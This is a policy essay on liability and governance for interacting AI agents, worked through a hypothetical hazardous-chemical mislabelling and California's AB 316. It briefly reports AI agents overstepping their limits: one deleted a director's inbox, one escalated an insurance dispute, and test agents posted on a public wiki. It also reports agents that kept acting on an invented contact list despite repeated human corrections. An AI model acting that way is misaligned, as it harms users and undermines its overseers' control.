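Under "singular governance", one organisation runs every agent and can inspect, change or stop any of them. The main dangers are misunderstandings and errors that spread. In one public experiment, an agent invented a contact list and asked a second agent to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied it should hold 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as proof that the list had existed and become corrupted, and they all tried to recover it, though people repeatedly told them there had never been a list.

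An organisation that controls all its agents can prevent this in several ways. It can make them exchange information in a fixed format, so that fewer errors pass as valid messages. It can use different models, which are less likely to share a blind spot, or add an agent to keep the others on task. It can also save the group's work at intervals and restore the last good copy.

"Federated governance" covers agents from several organisations that have agreed on common rules. The Gradient Institute compares it to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine even though it involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems. The agreement can require members to test their agents and share monitoring data, and it can set up a process for disputes. A shared service can verify identities and pause activity when, for example, prices start moving together. But no single member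 can inspect or change everyone's agents, and those agents may be working for people with opposing interests.

In "open environments", the agents have no common authority. A company may not know who owns the agent it is dealing with, or whether other agents that vouch for that agent have the same owner. The company loses shared monitoring and the shared ability to pause agents, and it has no right to test the other side's agent.

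The company is left with control over its own agent. It can restrict the agent to a few tools and a narrow task, which is safe but makes the agent less useful. Or it can let the agent deal only with other agents that prove they meet a voluntary standard. That would require identity registers and reputation systems that are not yet widely available, and someone could manipulate those too.

The framework is helpful because a regulator must assign each duty to somebody who can carry it out. A group can change tiers quickly, though. OpenAI's test agents were under singular governance until some of them began writing on a public German wiki. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also does not directly analyse dealings between consumers' agents, which probably made up much of Moltbook, and it leaves out failures caused by people who break rules they have agreed to.

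### One wrong label, three companies

Suppose a supplier's agent sells 40 drums of pool chlorine to a family-run swimming pool and mistakenly labels them as ordinary cleaning products. The pool's agent copies the label into a transport order and hires a carrier. The carrier's agent puts the drums on a truck also carrying paint thinner. A drum leaks, the truck catches fire, and the fire destroys a bakery next to the depot, causing $1 million of damage.

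Each agent could have caught the mistake. The supplier's agent had the correct safety sheet. The pool's agent had ordered the same drums twenty times, always with a hazard label, and the carrier's agent could see the word "chlorine" in the order. A fixed message format would not have been enough, because "not hazardous" is a valid entry. Someone would also have had to add a check that compared the label with the product.

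| | One company owns all three agents | Three companies share a platform with rules | The agents met on the open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the shipment? | The company | The platform or any of the three | Whoever notices, but only through its own agent or by warning the others |
| Who has the records? | The company | The platform, if its rules require a log | Each company has part of them, if it kept any |
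| Who might pay the bakery? | The company | Any of the three, which then settle up under their agreement | Whoever the bakery can identify and prove a case against |

The last column is the worst for both the bakery and prevention. If the supplier finds its mistake an hour after the sale, it can tell the pool, but it may not know which carrier has the drums. If the pool's agent hired the carrier without asking anyone, the pool may not know either.

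### What AB 316 settles

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the bakery sued in California, the carrier could not defend itself by saying that its agent had loaded the truck without instructions.

The law does not make the carrier liable, however. The bakery would still have to prove its case, and the carrier could argue that it had taken reasonable care or that the supplier was to blame. Each of the three companies could therefore blame somebody else's AI instead of its own. The developers of the three agents could do the same, which makes six possible defendants.

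Srinivasan argues in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that when several companies' agents interact, AB 316 does not specify which company loses the defence. That is probably too pessimistic. The wording covers anyone who developed, modified or used the AI that allegedly caused the harm, so all six would lose the defence. The harder questions are how they should divide the damages and whether a company "uses" an agent that its own agent hired. It seems reasonable to say it does if the company let its agent do the hiring, but AB 316 leaves that to the courts.

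### Dividing the bill

Srinivasan suggests three ways legislators could allocate liability among developers: joint and several liability, shares in proportion to fault, and a presumption against the developer of the orchestrating agent. The same rules could apply to the companies that use the agents.

Suppose a court finds the supplier 50% at fault, the pool 20% and the carrier 30%. The supplier is a two-person firm with $50,000 and no insurance. Under joint and several liability, the bakery can claim the whole $1 million from any of them, and whoever pays can seek contributions from the others. Under proportional liability, each owes only its own share, so the bakery loses whatever the supplier cannot pay. A court could also divide the supplier's missing $450,000 between the other two in proportion to their fault.

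| Rule | Bakery receives | Supplier pays | Pool pays | Carrier pays |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Joint and several, if the bakery collects from the pool | $1,000,000 | $50,000 | $650,000 | $300,000 |
| Shares by fault | $550,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Shares by fault, with the missing money divided | $1,000,000 | $50,000 | $380,000 | $570,000 |

Joint and several liability comes closest to treating the three agents as a single system, because the bakery does not have to work out how much of the fire each one caused. It is the best of these rules for victims, but it can be very hard on a minor participant. Dividing the missing money is fairer to the pool and still pays the bakery in full, but a court would need enough evidence to set the percentages.

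A presumption against the orchestrator's developer shifts the burden of proof, so legislators could combine it with any of the rules in the table. Here the pool's agent is the orchestrator because it placed the order and hired the carrier. The company that built it would be primarily responsible unless it could show otherwise, perhaps by producing the supplier's false label. The bakery would have one obvious defendant, and developers would have a strong reason to keep good records.

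The presumption fits less well when the agents form a chain and none of them is in charge. If the carrier's agent had hired a second carrier's agent, it and the agent that hired it would each have organised part of the shipment. On Moltbook there was usually no orchestrator, and the developer may have had no say in which agents worked together. Srinivasan points out that the law on component parts assumes a manufacturer picks the parts of its product in advance, whereas an orchestrator may pick another company's agent during a task.

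### Missing records

Any rule that depends on fault will fail if nobody recorded what the agents told each other. Li, an actuary at the insurer Amerisure, describes two incidents in which it was hard to reconstruct what an OpenClaw agent had done and why. In one, the agent deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory, and in the other, an agent escalated a dispute with an insurance company. Each incident involved only one agent, and the actions of a chain of three would usually be harder to reconstruct.

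Srinivasan would require a log of every handoff, showing which agent acted, who developed it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Verified identities would connect each entry to a responsible developer. This requirement is sensible for orders and payments, where the record would be short, but less so for every message between two agents chatting on Moltbook.

Courts could give companies a reason to keep these logs by presuming that a company without one passed on the error. In the chlorine case, the carrier could show that it didn't invent the false label by producing the order it received, though it might still be at fault for ignoring the word "chlorine". The presumption would help a small company with good records more than a large one without them.

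### Small deployers and open-source developers

The owners of the swimming pool could object that joint and several liability exposes them to a $650,000 loss when they were only 20% at fault and did not choose the carrier themselves. They also cannot examine the model inside their agent, and would have little bargaining power if its developer's contract passed the risk to them. A large chain could absorb the loss or buy insurance. Small firms may find insurance expensive or unavailable because, as the actuary explains, agents behave unpredictably and have limited records, which makes the risk hard to price.

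These are good reasons to prefer dividing the missing money, and to let small firms limit their exposure by limiting their agents. If the pool's agent had needed a person's approval to ship any chemical, the owners would have had a chance to notice the missing label. But small firms shouldn't be exempt altogether, because the bakery may be just as small as the pool, and it never chose to use an agent.

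Open-source developers have a stronger case against the presumption. If the pool's agent ran on OpenClaw, the people who wrote that software would be presumed mainly responsible for the fire, though they earned nothing from the pool and could not have stopped the pool's copy of the software. They might not be able to rebut the presumption, since the logs would be on the pool's computer and the pool could have altered the code. Some developers would probably stop publishing their work rather than take that risk.

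The presumption should therefore apply to a developer that hosts the agent or has access to its records, and otherwise to whoever runs it. Developers of free software should still be liable under the ordinary rules for their own carelessness. If OpenClaw's developers knew that a fault in it was deleting hazard labels and did nothing, the blame would belong to them rather than the pool. A company also should not escape the presumption by giving away an agent's code while selling the service that runs it.

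A rule aimed only at orchestrators could also leave the developers of the underlying models with too little liability. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, considers the remaining gaps in liability especially important for model developers. If all three agents had missed the chlorine because they ran on the same model and it had a blind spot, the model's developer should bear part of the cost, even though it controlled none of the businesses.
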